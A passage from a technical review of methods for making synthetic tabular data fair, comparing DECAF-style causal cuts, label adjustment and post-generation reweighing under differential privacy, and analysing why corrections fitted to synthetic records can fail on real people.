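*Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* proposes FLIP, a generator that has no designated outcome. FLIP compresses each row into a short list of numbers, and a second phase of training makes the patterns in these numbers similar for men and women. The researchers then trained a model to predict sex from the other columns. At ε = 3, its balanced error rate was 68% higher with FLIP's data than with real data, compared with 26% higher with PreFair's. This comparison favors FLIP because PreFair is not designed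 to remove information about sex from the other columns. AUC on each dataset's usual task fell by 10% with FLIP and 16% with PreFair.

### Cutting links in ten generators

PreFair applies one fairness definition to one generator. Golob and colleagues built all three of DECAF's definitions into ten generators from four families:

- marginals-based generators: MST, PrivBayes and PrivSyn, all with differential privacy
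- causal GANs: DECAF, a version that encodes columns as CTGAN does, and a differentially private version of each
- causal diffusion: a small diffusion model for each column, with and without differential privacy
- causal TabPFN: a tabular foundation model, with no private version

The GAN, diffusion and TabPFN generators follow a directed causal graph, so the program can cut an edge as DECAF does, replacing the parent's value with a random one without retraining. TabPFN receives the real rows as examples and predicts approval from its parents in the graph. To cut the edge from one of those parents, the program uses that parent's value from another row chosen at random.

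A marginals-based generator has an undirected graph whose links are the pairs of columns it measures. Before fitting, the program checks each new pair and excludes it if, together with the pairs already chosen, it would complete a forbidden chain from the protected attribute to the outcome. This check is more flexible than PreFair's rule. In the loan example, conditional fairness would allow the link between repayment history and approval as long as history has no other link to sex. Under demographic parity, every chain is forbidden, so the graph splits into two unconnected parts, for instance one with sex, job type and income and one with history and approval. DECAF's cuts for demographic parity also left history as the only useful column.

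Golob and colleagues used two datasets, Adult and COMPAS, with three lists of protected and admissible columns for each, and five random seeds. They ran the six private generators at ε = 1, 10 and 1,000 and the other four at a single setting each, which makes 22 settings. They ran every combination with no cuts and with the cuts for each of the three definitions, for a total of 22 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,640 runs.

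Because results varied about as much between seeds as between definitions, Golob and colleagues compared each run with a matched run without cuts that used the same dataset, generator, privacy budget, column list and seed. They measured the demographic parity gap on real held-out people. When a list had several protected attributes, they reported the largest of the attributes' gaps.

The table below gives averages for a random forest, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in the gap. The private generators ran at ε = 10. The averages exclude cases where the synthetic data gave an AUC of 0.6 or less without cuts. Classifiers trained on real data reached an AUC of 0.863 on Adult and 0.697 on COMPAS.

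| Family and cuts | Adult: gap (change) | Adult: AUC | COMPAS: gap (change) | COMPAS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marginals-based**, no cuts | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.125 (−0.086 ± 0.024) | 0.737 | 0.178 (−0.056 ± 0.033) | 0.644 |
| Demographic parity | 0.103 (−0.108 ± 0.027) | 0.640 | 0.168 (−0.066 ± 0.034) | 0.626 |
| **Causal GAN**, no cuts | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
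| Conditional fairness | 0.036 (−0.128 ± 0.033) | 0.612 | 0.219 (−0.035 ± 0.038) | 0.620 |
| Demographic parity | 0.018 (−0.147 ± 0.032) | 0.535 | 0.160 (−0.094 ± 0.048) | 0.554 |
| **Causal diffusion**, no cuts | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.039 (−0.121 ± 0.010) | 0.622 | 0.159 (−0.060 ± 0.036) | 0.601 |
| Demographic parity | 0.025 (−0.135 ± 0.011) | 0.493 | 0.137 (−0.081 ± 0.043) | 0.515 |
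| **Causal TabPFN**, no cuts | 0.200 | 0.846 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.081 (−0.119 ± 0.011) | 0.655 | 0.225 (−0.113 ± 0.035) | 0.633 |
| Demographic parity | 0.056 (−0.144 ± 0.011) | 0.489 | 0.104 (−0.234 ± 0.024) | 0.536 |

The cuts narrowed the average gap in every family, so the method does not depend on DECAF's GAN. On Adult, conditional fairness reduced causal diffusion's gap from 0.159 to 0.039, but it also lowered AUC by 0.183, to 0.622. Marginals-based generators removed less of the gap, but their AUC fell by only 0.057. Their gap narrowed by about 0.015 for each 0.01 of AUC lost, compared with 0.007 for diffusion.

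Golob and colleagues attribute this difference to how the cuts work. Under conditional fairness, each removed link narrowed the gap by about 0.03 on either kind of graph, but it lowered AUC by 0.033 on a causal graph and by only 0.014 on an undirected one. A marginals-based generator fits its model without the forbidden pair from the start, so it never has to extrapolate to unfamiliar combinations of parent values, as DECAF does after a cut.

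Some of the effects could be zero. The interval for conditional fairness with causal GANs on COMPAS runs from −0.073 to +0.003. Fairness through unawareness, which removes only the direct link, had no clear effect on Adult in any family. The changes ranged from −0.001 to −0.020, and every interval included zero. On COMPAS it narrowed the gap by 0.039 to 0.111. Conditional fairness narrowed it little more, probably because it removed an average of only 1.67 links from the COMPAS causal graph, compared with 1.33 for unawareness. The intervals also give little idea of what would happen on a third dataset, since they come from only two.

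The demographic parity results on Adult are less impressive when read alongside the AUCs. With diffusion and TabPFN, the classifiers ranked people no better than chance, and with the GANs only slightly better. Golob and colleagues' control, which scrambles labels, suggests that the loss of accuracy alone would close most of the gap for diffusion and TabPFN. Only the marginals-based generators kept an AUC well above 0.5, and their demographic parity gap was still 0.103.

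A standard quality check would not reveal this loss. The cuts changed the average distance between real and synthetic pair frequencies by only 0.001 to 0.003, although average AUC fell by about 0.08 for conditional fairness and 0.16 for demographic parity. Most pairs of columns don't include the outcome, so damage to the few that do barely changes the average over all pairs. Before releasing such a table, a publisher should train a classifier on it and test that classifier on real people's data.

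The private version of DECAF's GAN gave every synthetic person the same outcome in 168 of its 360 runs (47%). A classifier trained on such a table has a gap of zero, so comparing generators by their gaps alone might lead someone to pick the broken one. This GAN's discriminator evidently failed under the noise of private training. With CTGAN's column encoding, the failure occurred in one of 360 runs, and with diffusion it never occurred.

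The privacy budget made little difference otherwise. The gap after the cuts for conditional fairness, averaged over the private generators, was between 0.09 and 0.13 at all three values of ε. Golob and colleagues recommend marginals-based generators when privacy and resemblance to the real data matter most, diffusion when the gap under conditional fairness matters most, and TabPFN when the publisher needs no formal privacy guarantee. Their recommendation of TabPFN is based largely on its AUC without cuts. After the cuts for conditional fairness, its AUC was lower than that of the marginals-based generators on both datasets.

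### Adjusting the label as the generator produces it

A generator that produces one column at a time can produce the approval label last. For each synthetic applicant, it calculates a probability of approval, then draws the label at random with that probability. The bank can change the probability just before the draw without altering the other columns.

Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, do this by matching ranks, much as the disparate impact remover does for features. They take 100 evenly spaced quantiles of the women's probabilities and fit a linear function that maps them onto the men's. Each woman's new probability is

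p′ = λ × f(p) + (1 − λ) × p

where f is the fitted function and λ sets the strength of the correction. If a woman has a probability of 0.30 and f raises it to 0.50, she gets 0.40 at λ = 0.5. The bank can change λ, or choose a different protected attribute, without retraining the generator. Since only women's probabilities change, the overall approval rate rises. In the earlier table with approval rates of 50% and 25%, a full correction would raise the total from 40% to about 50%.

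Krchova and colleagues trained classifiers on ten synthetic versions of Adult and of the Dutch census and tested them on real held-out people. They averaged the size of the gap over 101 cutoffs from 0 to 1, because a bank may change its cutoff later. The results for a boosted-tree classifier on Adult were:

| Training data | Average gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.198 | 0.929 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 |
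| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.889 |

On the Dutch data, a similar classifier's gap fell from 0.291 to 0.019 and its AUC from 0.911 to 0.864. The correction removed nearly all of the gap and lowered AUC by at most 5 points, far less than the causal cuts did on Adult. The two studies used different generators and averaged the gap differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The methods also have different aims. A cut for demographic parity discards every column that depends on sex, while the label adjustment keeps those columns useful for ranking women against other women and men against other men.

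After the adjustment, a man and a woman with the same file have different probabilities of approval. A classifier can learn that difference only if it receives the applicant's sex or can infer it from other columns, so a US lender that has to leave sex out would probably get a smaller improvement.

Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025), in *TABFAIRGDT*, adjust labels without using sex in this way. Their generator uses a decision tree to sort synthetic applicants into small groups with similar files, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same probability of approval. An algorithm picks the leaves where reversing the decision would narrow the gap most for the least loss of accuracy. In those leaves the new probability is

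p′ = (1 − λ) × p + λ × (1 − p)

If 80% of the applicants in a leaf were approved, the correction lowers that share to 62% at λ = 0.3 and to 20% at λ = 1. Men and women with the same file still have the same chance of approval, so a classifier doesn't need their sex as an input to learn the correction. But the full correction is harsh, because it refuses most applicants in a leaf where the officers approved most. Panagiotou and colleagues also report that enforcing fairness while the generator was still producing the features could create unrealistic rows.

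Labels can sometimes be adjusted using only the synthetic table, without access to the generator. Krchova and colleagues generated a synthetic table, then trained a separate classifier on it and used that classifier's probabilities to redraw the women's labels. *TabularARGN* (Tiwald, Krchova and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source generator from the same company that offers fair sampling as an option. The generator learns to predict each column from any subset of the others, so the user can choose which column it generates last. It can also be trained with differential privacy.

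### Correcting the finished table

Someone who receives an uncorrected synthetic table can apply reweighing, massaging or any of the other corrections for real data, as long as the table includes the protected attribute. If the generator was differentially private, this costs no further privacy, thanks to the post-processing property. The proof is short. Let M be the generator, f the correction and T any set of corrected tables, and let f⁻¹(T) be all the uncorrected tables that f would turn into a member of T. For two real datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record,

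Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T]

The middle inequality is the generator's guarantee, which holds for every set of tables, including f⁻¹(T). If the correction involves chance, as resampling does, the inequality holds for each outcome of the random draws and therefore on average. Angelozzi and Arcolezi rely on this property throughout their benchmark.

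The property requires that f never uses the real dataset D. If the bank tries five strengths of a correction and keeps the one with the smallest gap on the records used to fit the generator, its choice reveals something about those records. The bank could compare the strengths on other real applicants' records instead, but the generator's guarantee does not cover those applicants.

### Choosing a placement

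A bank can build a correction into the table it releases before, during or after generation. It can balance its records first, adjust the labels as it generates them, or relabel or resample the finished table before publishing it. Users can't drop any of these corrections, but they can easily ignore a column of weights. Golob and colleagues argue that only intervening in the generator gives a correction that stays with the table and that no user can drop. This is true in comparison with corrections that each user has to apply, but not in comparison with the other corrections a bank can make before release.

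A built-in correction helps if the bank doesn't trust every user to make one. But it gets in the way of other aims, such as measuring how unequally the officers treated men and women, because the corrected table no longer shows that inequality. The bank should therefore publish a description of what it changed.

For a public table with differential privacy and a known outcome, restricting a marginals-based generator is the best-supported choice. If the bank wants parity at every cutoff and the classifier may use the protected attribute, adjusting the labels seems to reduce AUC less, although the evidence covers two datasets and comes from the company that sells the generator. Correcting the real records before generation has the weakest support.

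| Placement | Who can do it | What they need | Effect on differential privacy | Can a later user undo it? | When to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the generator | Whoever holds the real records | Real records with group and label | Can weaken the guarantee | No | The bank can't modify its generator and promises no differential privacy |
| Inside the generator | Whoever runs the generator and can modify it | Real records and a list of column roles, plus a causal graph for GANs, diffusion and TabPFN | None, if the list and graph don't come from the private records | No, but other outcomes may be unprotected | A public release with a known outcome |
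| At the output | Whoever runs the generator, or anyone with the table and a separate classifier | Probabilities for the label, and the protected attribute | None, if the generator is private and the adjustment uses only its output | No, if the bank publishes only the adjusted labels | The bank wants to try several strengths without retraining |
| After the generator | Anyone with the table | The synthetic table, including the protected attribute | None, if the correction uses only the table | Yes, if the original table is available | A user has an uncorrected table and knows the task |

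## Why a correction fitted to synthetic records can miss on real people

Correcting a synthetic table balances the artificial applicants in it, but the classifier will be used on real applicants. A classifier can be fair on the distribution of the training records and unfair on that of the real population, which Van Breugel and colleagues call P′ and P in *DECAF*.

In an extreme case, someone could make any table fair with respect to itself by filling in the sex column at random. Every reweighing weight would then be about 1, the correlation remover would subtract almost nothing, and a test on held-out rows of the table would find no gap. The gap would still return among real people, as it did when the bank removed the arrows leading out of sex, because the classifier would still favour technical jobs. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), which presents a generator meant to produce fairer tables, warns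 that a model trained on such data "may appear fair while operating in a biased world".

Ordinary generators can cause milder versions of this problem by accident. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measured gaps in private synthetic data but, as Angelozzi and Arcolezi point out, did not test whether corrections still work. These studies show how a synthetic table differs from the real one before any correction, so the effect on a correction is partly inferred.

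### Group sizes and label rates

Reweighing depends only on how many records fall into each combination of group and label, and some generators change these counts a lot. *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* (Pereira et al., 2024) compared eight private generators. In the real Adult data, 10.9% of women and 30.3% of men have a high income. At ε = 5, AIM reproduced these rates almost exactly (11.0% and 30.3%). PrivBayes raised the women's rate to 25.9% and the men's to 34.2%, while PATE-GAN produced 12.5% for women and 14.4% for men. DP-GAN widened the difference, with 6.1% for women and 30.7% for men.

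If a third of the records are women, reweighing gives a high-income woman a weight of 2.2 in the real table and 1.2 in the PrivBayes table. The smaller weight balances the PrivBayes table, where high-income women are less unusual, but it would not balance the real one. If the other columns distinguish real men from real women better than they distinguish synthetic men from synthetic women, some of the gap will return when the classifier is used on real people.

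*Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) explains why PrivBayes makes group sizes more even. PrivBayes adds noise to each count and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a combination of values has no real records and the noise is equally likely to be +10 or −10. Its count becomes either 10 or 0, an average of 5. A count of 5,000 never goes negative, so it doesn't change on average. Rare combinations therefore make up a larger share of the synthetic data than of the real data, and common ones a smaller share, which Ganev and colleagues call a Robin Hood effect.

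PATE-GAN had the opposite effect, called a Matthew effect. When women made up less than 10% of the Adult records, it generated hardly any women except at the strictest privacy setting. Reweighing can't repair this, because it leaves each group's total weight unchanged. If 400 of 1,000 real applicants are women but the generator produces only 50, the women's weights still add up to 50 after reweighing.

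### Links between the group and its proxies

In the loan example used for DECAF, 70% of men and 30% of women have technical jobs. Suppose a generator weakens this link, so that the synthetic table has 60% and 40% instead. If a classifier approves only people with technical jobs, the gap between men's and women's approval rates is 20 points on synthetic people and 40 points on real ones.

Now the bank fits a correlation remover to the synthetic table, with a technical job coded as 1 and a clerical job as 0. The difference between the averages is 0.2, and half the applicants are women, so the remover subtracts 0.1 from every man's value and adds 0.1 to every woman's. Here is what happens to the averages:

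| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, before | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Synthetic, after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Real, before | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Real, after | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The correction is perfect on synthetic applicants and leaves half the difference among real ones. In general, if the real difference is Δ and the generator reproduces a share r of it, the remover leaves

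Δ − rΔ = (1 − r)Δ

If the generator exaggerates the link, r is greater than 1 and the correction overshoots. With 80% and 20% in the synthetic table, r would be 1.5, and real women would end up with the higher average. A bank that still has real applications could calculate the shift from them, but a researcher with only the synthetic table can't.

In a very similar experiment, Pereira and colleagues trained logistic regressions on synthetic data and tested them on synthetic and real people. The table gives the demographic parity gaps in percentage points at ε = 5. On Adult, the classifiers predict a high income more often for men, and on COMPAS they predict reoffending more often for Black defendants.

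| Training data | Adult: synthetic people | Adult: real people | COMPAS: synthetic people | COMPAS: real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 18.9 | – | 20.5 |
| AIM | 18.4 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 20.7 |
| MST | 7.2 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 18.2 |
| PrivBayes | 4.3 | 5.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |

With MST's version of COMPAS, the gap was 10 points on synthetic defendants and 18 on real ones. The training procedure was the same for both tests, so the gap was presumably smaller on synthetic defendants because the Black and white ones differ less in charges, prior crimes and age than real ones do. Several of the same researchers had warned in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (2021) that tests on synthetic data can give wrong estimates of a model's performance on real data. This is a problem for proposals to audit with synthetic data, such as *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private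 Synthetic Data* (2025). An auditor using AIM's tables would have been wrong by less than a point, but one using MST's version of COMPAS would have missed almost half the gap.

A generator can also undo a correction already made to the real data. Pereira and colleagues prepared a second version of COMPAS by relabelling defendants near the decision boundary, as massaging does. A classifier trained on the relabelled real table had a gap of 2.5 points. With AIM's synthetic version of that table the gap was 0.9 points, but with MST's it was 18.5, as if nobody had changed the labels. A likely reason is that relabelling works by making the label depend on race in a way that offsets proxies such as prior crimes. If MST's tree doesn't link race directly to the label, the offset disappears and the effect of the proxies remains.

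### Why a generator fits one group worse

Recent work suggests that generators still lose such links, mainly for minorities. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) tested marginals-based generators on nearly 490,000 US census records, with about ten white people for every Black person. For each group, they compared how often pairs of values occur in the real and synthetic tables, scoring the difference from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

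| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, no privacy noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| MST, no privacy noise | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| AIM fitted to each group separately, no privacy noise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The error for Black people was two to four times as large as for white people, even without privacy noise. A generator that misses the link between race and another attribute could cause this. Suppose there are ten white applicants for every Black applicant, 55% of white applicants and 33% of Black applicants own a home, and the generator doesn't connect home ownership to race. The synthetic data then gives both groups the overall rate, (10 × 55 + 33) / 11 = 53%, which is wrong by 2 points for white applicants and 20 for Black applicants.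 The 22-point difference between the groups is missing from the synthetic table, so a correlation remover fitted to that table would not remove it from the real data.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. When Andrey and colleagues fitted AIM to each group separately, the error for Black people fell by about three-quarters, even though the number of records stayed the same. A shortage of records therefore can't be the main cause here.

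Their simulations separate the possible causes more clearly. They created tables with six two-valued columns and varied two things about one group: its size, from half the records to a tenth, and how complex the dependencies among its columns were. Smaller groups fared worse with every generator. Groups with complex dependencies fared worse when the generator's graph was too simple to represent them. AIM without privacy noise handled a group with complex dependencies when it made up half the records, but did worse when the group was also small, probably because it selected a graph that fit the majority.

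AIM did much better in Pereira and colleagues' tests, but those were easier. Their version of COMPAS had only three features besides race and the label. Women are about a third of Adult, while Black people were only about a tenth of the census records. A bad fit also doesn't always mean bad predictions. With AIM and no privacy noise, AUC on real people was 0.7 points lower for white men and 1.5 points lower for Black women than with training on real data. Fitting MST separately to each group improved the fit for Black people but raised the AUC loss for Black men from 8 points to 16. Andrey and colleagues did not measure demographic parity gaps, so the effect of the missing links on approval rates is an inference.

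### Missing and invented combinations

Some combinations of values are so rare that a generator may drop them. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) counts fewer than 200 non-white women with a high income in the Adult dataset, 0.5% of the records. In an image experiment, when Ganev and colleagues cut the handwritten eights to a tenth of their usual number, PATE-GAN produced no eights, even without privacy noise.

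*The ontological politics of synthetic data* (Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson, 2025) reports similar losses in synthetic versions of 1990 US census data. The real table had 40 countries of origin and a GAN's version had 31, according to PsyPost's *Intersectional hallucinations*, written by one of the researchers. The researchers could restore the missing countries by adjusting the method, but the table still contained invented combinations of values, which they call intersectional hallucinations. In their view, no generator can avoid these entirely, because a table without them would be a copy of the original.

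Both errors affect reweighing. Suppose the bank balances approvals across sex and age together, and a fair share of approvals for women over 60 would be 24. The real table has 3, so each gets a weight of 8. If noise raises the count to 12, the weight falls to 2. If the generator drops all 3, there are no approvals to reweigh, and the classifier trains only on refusals for women over 60.

Invented combinations are often harmless, though. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) tested seven generators on thousands of tables drawn from 12 health datasets. In the median synthetic dataset, 99.1% of the records matched nobody in the real population, since almost any new row in a table with many columns is a combination that no real person has. This share had no detectable effect on how well classifiers predicted for most generators, and a tiny effect for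 the others. However, the study measured overall performance, not gaps between groups, and the combinations that matter for a correction are those of group, label and strong proxies.

Not all generators drop rare combinations either. The 2024 comparison found that CART, which is based on decision trees, could reliably produce records even for the smallest subgroups in Adult.

### Privacy noise and small groups

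Differential privacy adds about as much noise to a small count as to a large one. If the noise typically moves a count by 20, the error is 1% for 2,000 approved men and 50% for 40 approved women over 60. Reweighing then increases the effect of these errors by giving the most weight to records in the smallest cells, where the noise has distorted the relationships most.

Ganev and colleagues varied the share of women in the Adult dataset from 50% down to 1%, keeping half the labels positive in each group. When they trained private classifiers on real records with equal numbers of men and women, accuracy fell more for women than for men only at ε = 0.1 or below. When women made up 1% of the records, accuracy fell more for women even at ε = 100. Classifiers trained on synthetic tables from PrivBayes behaved much the same, even though PrivBayes had increased the number of women, because the extra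 rows came from noise and added no information about real women.

The evidence is weaker at ordinary privacy budgets and for larger groups. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 8 and found that results differed more between repeated runs at the same budget than between budgets. In Pereira and colleagues' Adult experiment, training on AIM's table instead of real data lowered accuracy by 0.5 points for women and 1.0 for men. In the census experiment, AIM fitted Black people's records better at ε = 1 than without noise.

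*Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* (Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on private synthetic images. According to Ganev and colleagues' summary, predictions got much worse and the majority gained influence, but measures of group unfairness did not worsen. The study used one generator and balanced synthetic datasets, so it could not detect the changes in group size that Ganev and colleagues found. For current marginals-based generators, missing links between variables seem to be a bigger threat to a correction than noise, unless the group is very small or the privacy budget is very strict.

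### How these errors can shrink a gap

DECAF removes the direct link between sex and approval to achieve fairness through unawareness. If another generator loses that link by accident, its synthetic records contain less bias for a later correction to remove.

The gap can also shrink because the classifier makes fewer positive predictions for everyone. On Adult, the classifier trained on real data predicted a high income for 5.5% of women and 24.4% of men. The one trained on MST's table predicted it for 3.2% of women and 11.5% of men. The gap fell by more than half, but the ratio of women's rate to men's rose only from 0.23 to 0.28.

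PrivBayes had the smallest gap for Adult in the table above, about 5 points, but the classifier trained on its data predicted a high income for only 0.4% of women and 6.0% of men. Since 10.9% of women have a high income, the classifier identified at most 4% of those women. Its AUC was still 0.85, compared with 0.89 for real data, because AUC does not depend on the cutoff for predicting a high income.

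Trained on PATE-GAN's table, the classifier predicted a high income for practically nobody, so its gap was zero. It was correct for 89% of women and 70% of men because most people in Adult have a low income. Reweighing could not narrow a gap of zero, and if it restored some high-income predictions, it might well widen the gap.

Synthetic data can also exaggerate bias, which can make a correction look better than it is. At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN created a link between sex and the label in tables where Ganev and colleagues had removed it. Training on DP-GAN's version of Adult raised the gap on real people from 18.9 points to 34.6, so a correction could remove 15 points and still do no better than training on the uncorrected real table.

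## Experiments that apply the same correction to real and synthetic tables

If generators weaken the links that a correction relies on, correcting a synthetic table should leave a larger gap among real people than correcting the real one. Three studies can test this because each applied the same corrections to real records and synthetic versions of them, then tested the classifiers on real people. Their results differ on whether corrections work less well, better, or about equally well on synthetic data. Much of the difference comes from judging a correction by how much it improves fairness instead of by the gap that remains.

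### Reweighing hospital records

Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, applied HealthGAN, a GAN designed for medical tables, to two datasets. The first contains medical examination results, which classifiers use to predict cardiovascular disease, and the protected attribute is sex. The second is an excerpt from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. Classifiers use it to predict death within 30 days, and the comparison is between Black and white patients.

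The researchers split each real dataset ten times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. For each split, they fitted a new generator to the training records, produced 100,000 synthetic patients, and trained one random forest on the real training records and another on the synthetic ones. For each forest, they chose the cutoff with the best balanced accuracy. These uncorrected forests were the baselines.

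In HealthGAN's synthetic version of MIMIC-III, the share of Black patients fell by about a third, from 9.9% to 6.5%, while the share of white patients rose from 71.2% to 75.5%. Reweighing can't make up for the missing patients. The shares of men and women hardly changed in either dataset. *FairTabGen* (2025), which generates health records with a language model, also found skewed racial shares in its synthetic version of MIMIC-IV, a later release of the database.

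HealthGAN also changed the gaps, but in opposite directions in the two datasets. The synthetic cardiovascular data gave an equal opportunity gap between men and women that was almost absent in the real data. The real MIMIC-III data gave a gap in favour of white patients. This gap was usually smaller with the synthetic data, but in some of the ten runs it favoured Black patients instead. Bhanot and colleagues count even the smaller gap as a defect, because they want research on synthetic patients to apply to real ones. They therefore want the synthetic table to reproduce the real bias, and corrections to have the same effect on both tables.

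Bhanot and colleagues then tried reweighing, an in-processing method and two methods that adjust cutoffs. The simpler cutoff method picks the cutoff with the smallest equalized odds gap, which is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. It considers only cutoffs with a balanced accuracy of at least 58%, not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. They also used this search after reweighing, so their reweighing results reflect both corrections.

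The table shows p-values from comparing the ten corrected classifiers with their uncorrected baselines. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the correction had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The average odds gap is the mean of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates.

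| Data and correction | Balanced accuracy | Equal opportunity | Average odds | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cardiovascular, real:** cutoff only | 0.203 | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.257 |
| Reweighing and cutoff | 0.093 | 0.287 | 0.494 | 0.205 |
| **Cardiovascular, synthetic:** cutoff only | 0.070 | 0.342 | 0.156 | 0.786 |
| Reweighing and cutoff | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.152 |
| **MIMIC-III, real:** cutoff only | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
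| Reweighing and cutoff | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| **MIMIC-III, synthetic:** cutoff only | 0.008 | 0.449 | 0.425 | 0.342 |
| Reweighing and cutoff | 0.004 | 0.467 | 0.544 | 0.322 |

Bhanot and colleagues conclude that corrections may be less effective on synthetic data. The MIMIC-III results fit this conclusion, since reweighing with a tuned cutoff significantly improved fairness only on the real data, although it significantly lowered balanced accuracy on both datasets. The cardiovascular results conflict with it, because reweighing changed fairness significantly only on the synthetic data.

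The starting gaps explain both results fairly well, because in each dataset reweighing had a significant effect on the table that started with the larger gap. In the synthetic MIMIC-III results, the gap also favoured white patients in some runs and Black patients in others. Correcting gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 to zero would leave their average unchanged, so a test of the average would not detect the correction. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the equalized odds gap has no sign and its p-value was also high.

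The table provides little evidence about the effect of reweighing on its own. On the real MIMIC-III data, tuning the cutoff alone produced significant improvements, so there is no evidence that reweighing added to them. On the synthetic cardiovascular data, tuning the cutoff had no clear effect, so reweighing probably helped there. But Bhanot and colleagues report 64 p-values for their corrections, and about three would fall below 0.05 by chance if no correction had any effect.

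Their other two methods add little evidence. The in-processing method has the same 16 p-values as the cutoff search, so either it changed nothing or the same results appear twice. The other cutoff method, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, significantly changed the gaps on both synthetic datasets, but it reversed the direction of the gap on the synthetic cardiovascular data and on the real MIMIC-III data.

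### Percentage gains on student records

Liu and colleagues tested more generators and more pre-processing methods. They used three datasets:

- 395 Portuguese school students, with sex as the protected attribute and passing mathematics as the label
- 5,550 Open University students, with disability as the protected attribute and passing the course as the label
- 21,792 US law students, with race as the protected attribute and passing the bar exam as the label

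They made synthetic versions with CTGAN, GReaT, DECAF, PATE-GAN at ε = 1, and ADS-GAN, a GAN that penalises rows too similar to real people's. They corrected each real and synthetic training table with suppression, the correlation remover, the disparate impact remover and reweighing, and trained four kinds of classifier on each result. To summarise fairness, they combined three measures into a score:

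score = 1 − (ABROCA + |error-rate gap| + |equal opportunity gap|) / 3

A score of 1 means no gap on any of the three. The table shows how much each correction changed the score, in percent, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Dataset and correction | Real | ADS-GAN | CTGAN | DECAF | GReaT | PATE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **School:** correlation remover | −0.5 | −3.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
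| Disparate impact remover | 1.9 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | −3.4 | 6.2 |
| Reweighing | 4.0 | −0.3 | −3.5 | −3.0 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| Suppression | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | −1.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| **Open University:** correlation remover | 9.6 | 13.4 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Reweighing | 11.5 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 15.5 |
| Suppression | 11.1 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
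| **Law:** correlation remover | 3.1 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.4 | 3.8 | −1.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Reweighing | 5.7 | 7.9 | 21.5 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 0.6 |
| Suppression | 3.3 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 0.6 |

Liu and colleagues support their conclusion that corrections help more on synthetic data by noting that the real table had the largest gain in only one of the 12 rows, reweighing on the school data. This is weak evidence of a difference, because each row compares one real table with the best of five synthetic ones. If the corrections worked equally well on all six tables and the gains differed only by chance, the real table would be expected to come first in about two of the 12 rows.

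Comparing each synthetic table with the real one separately is fairer. The synthetic table gained more in 37 of 60 comparisons, but this varied widely by generator, from 10 of 12 for CTGAN to 3 of 12 for DECAF. In support of their conclusion, Liu and colleagues also mistakenly write that reweighing improved DECAF's score on the Open University data by 17.7%, compared with 11.5% for real data. In their table, 17.7% is CTGAN's gain, and DECAF's is 7.3%, less than the gain on real data.

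The largest gains also started from the lowest scores. On the law data, reweighing raised CTGAN's score by 21.5%, from 0.75 to about 0.91 (0.75 × 1.215), and the real table's by 5.7%, from 0.87 to about 0.92 (0.87 × 1.057). The next table repeats this calculation for every generator. The scores after reweighing are estimates from rounded figures, so differences of 0.01 are not meaningful. The AUCs are those Liu and colleagues measured after reweighing.

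| Training data | Law: score before | Law: score after | Law: AUC | Open University: score before | Open University: score after | Open University: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| ADS-GAN | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| CTGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
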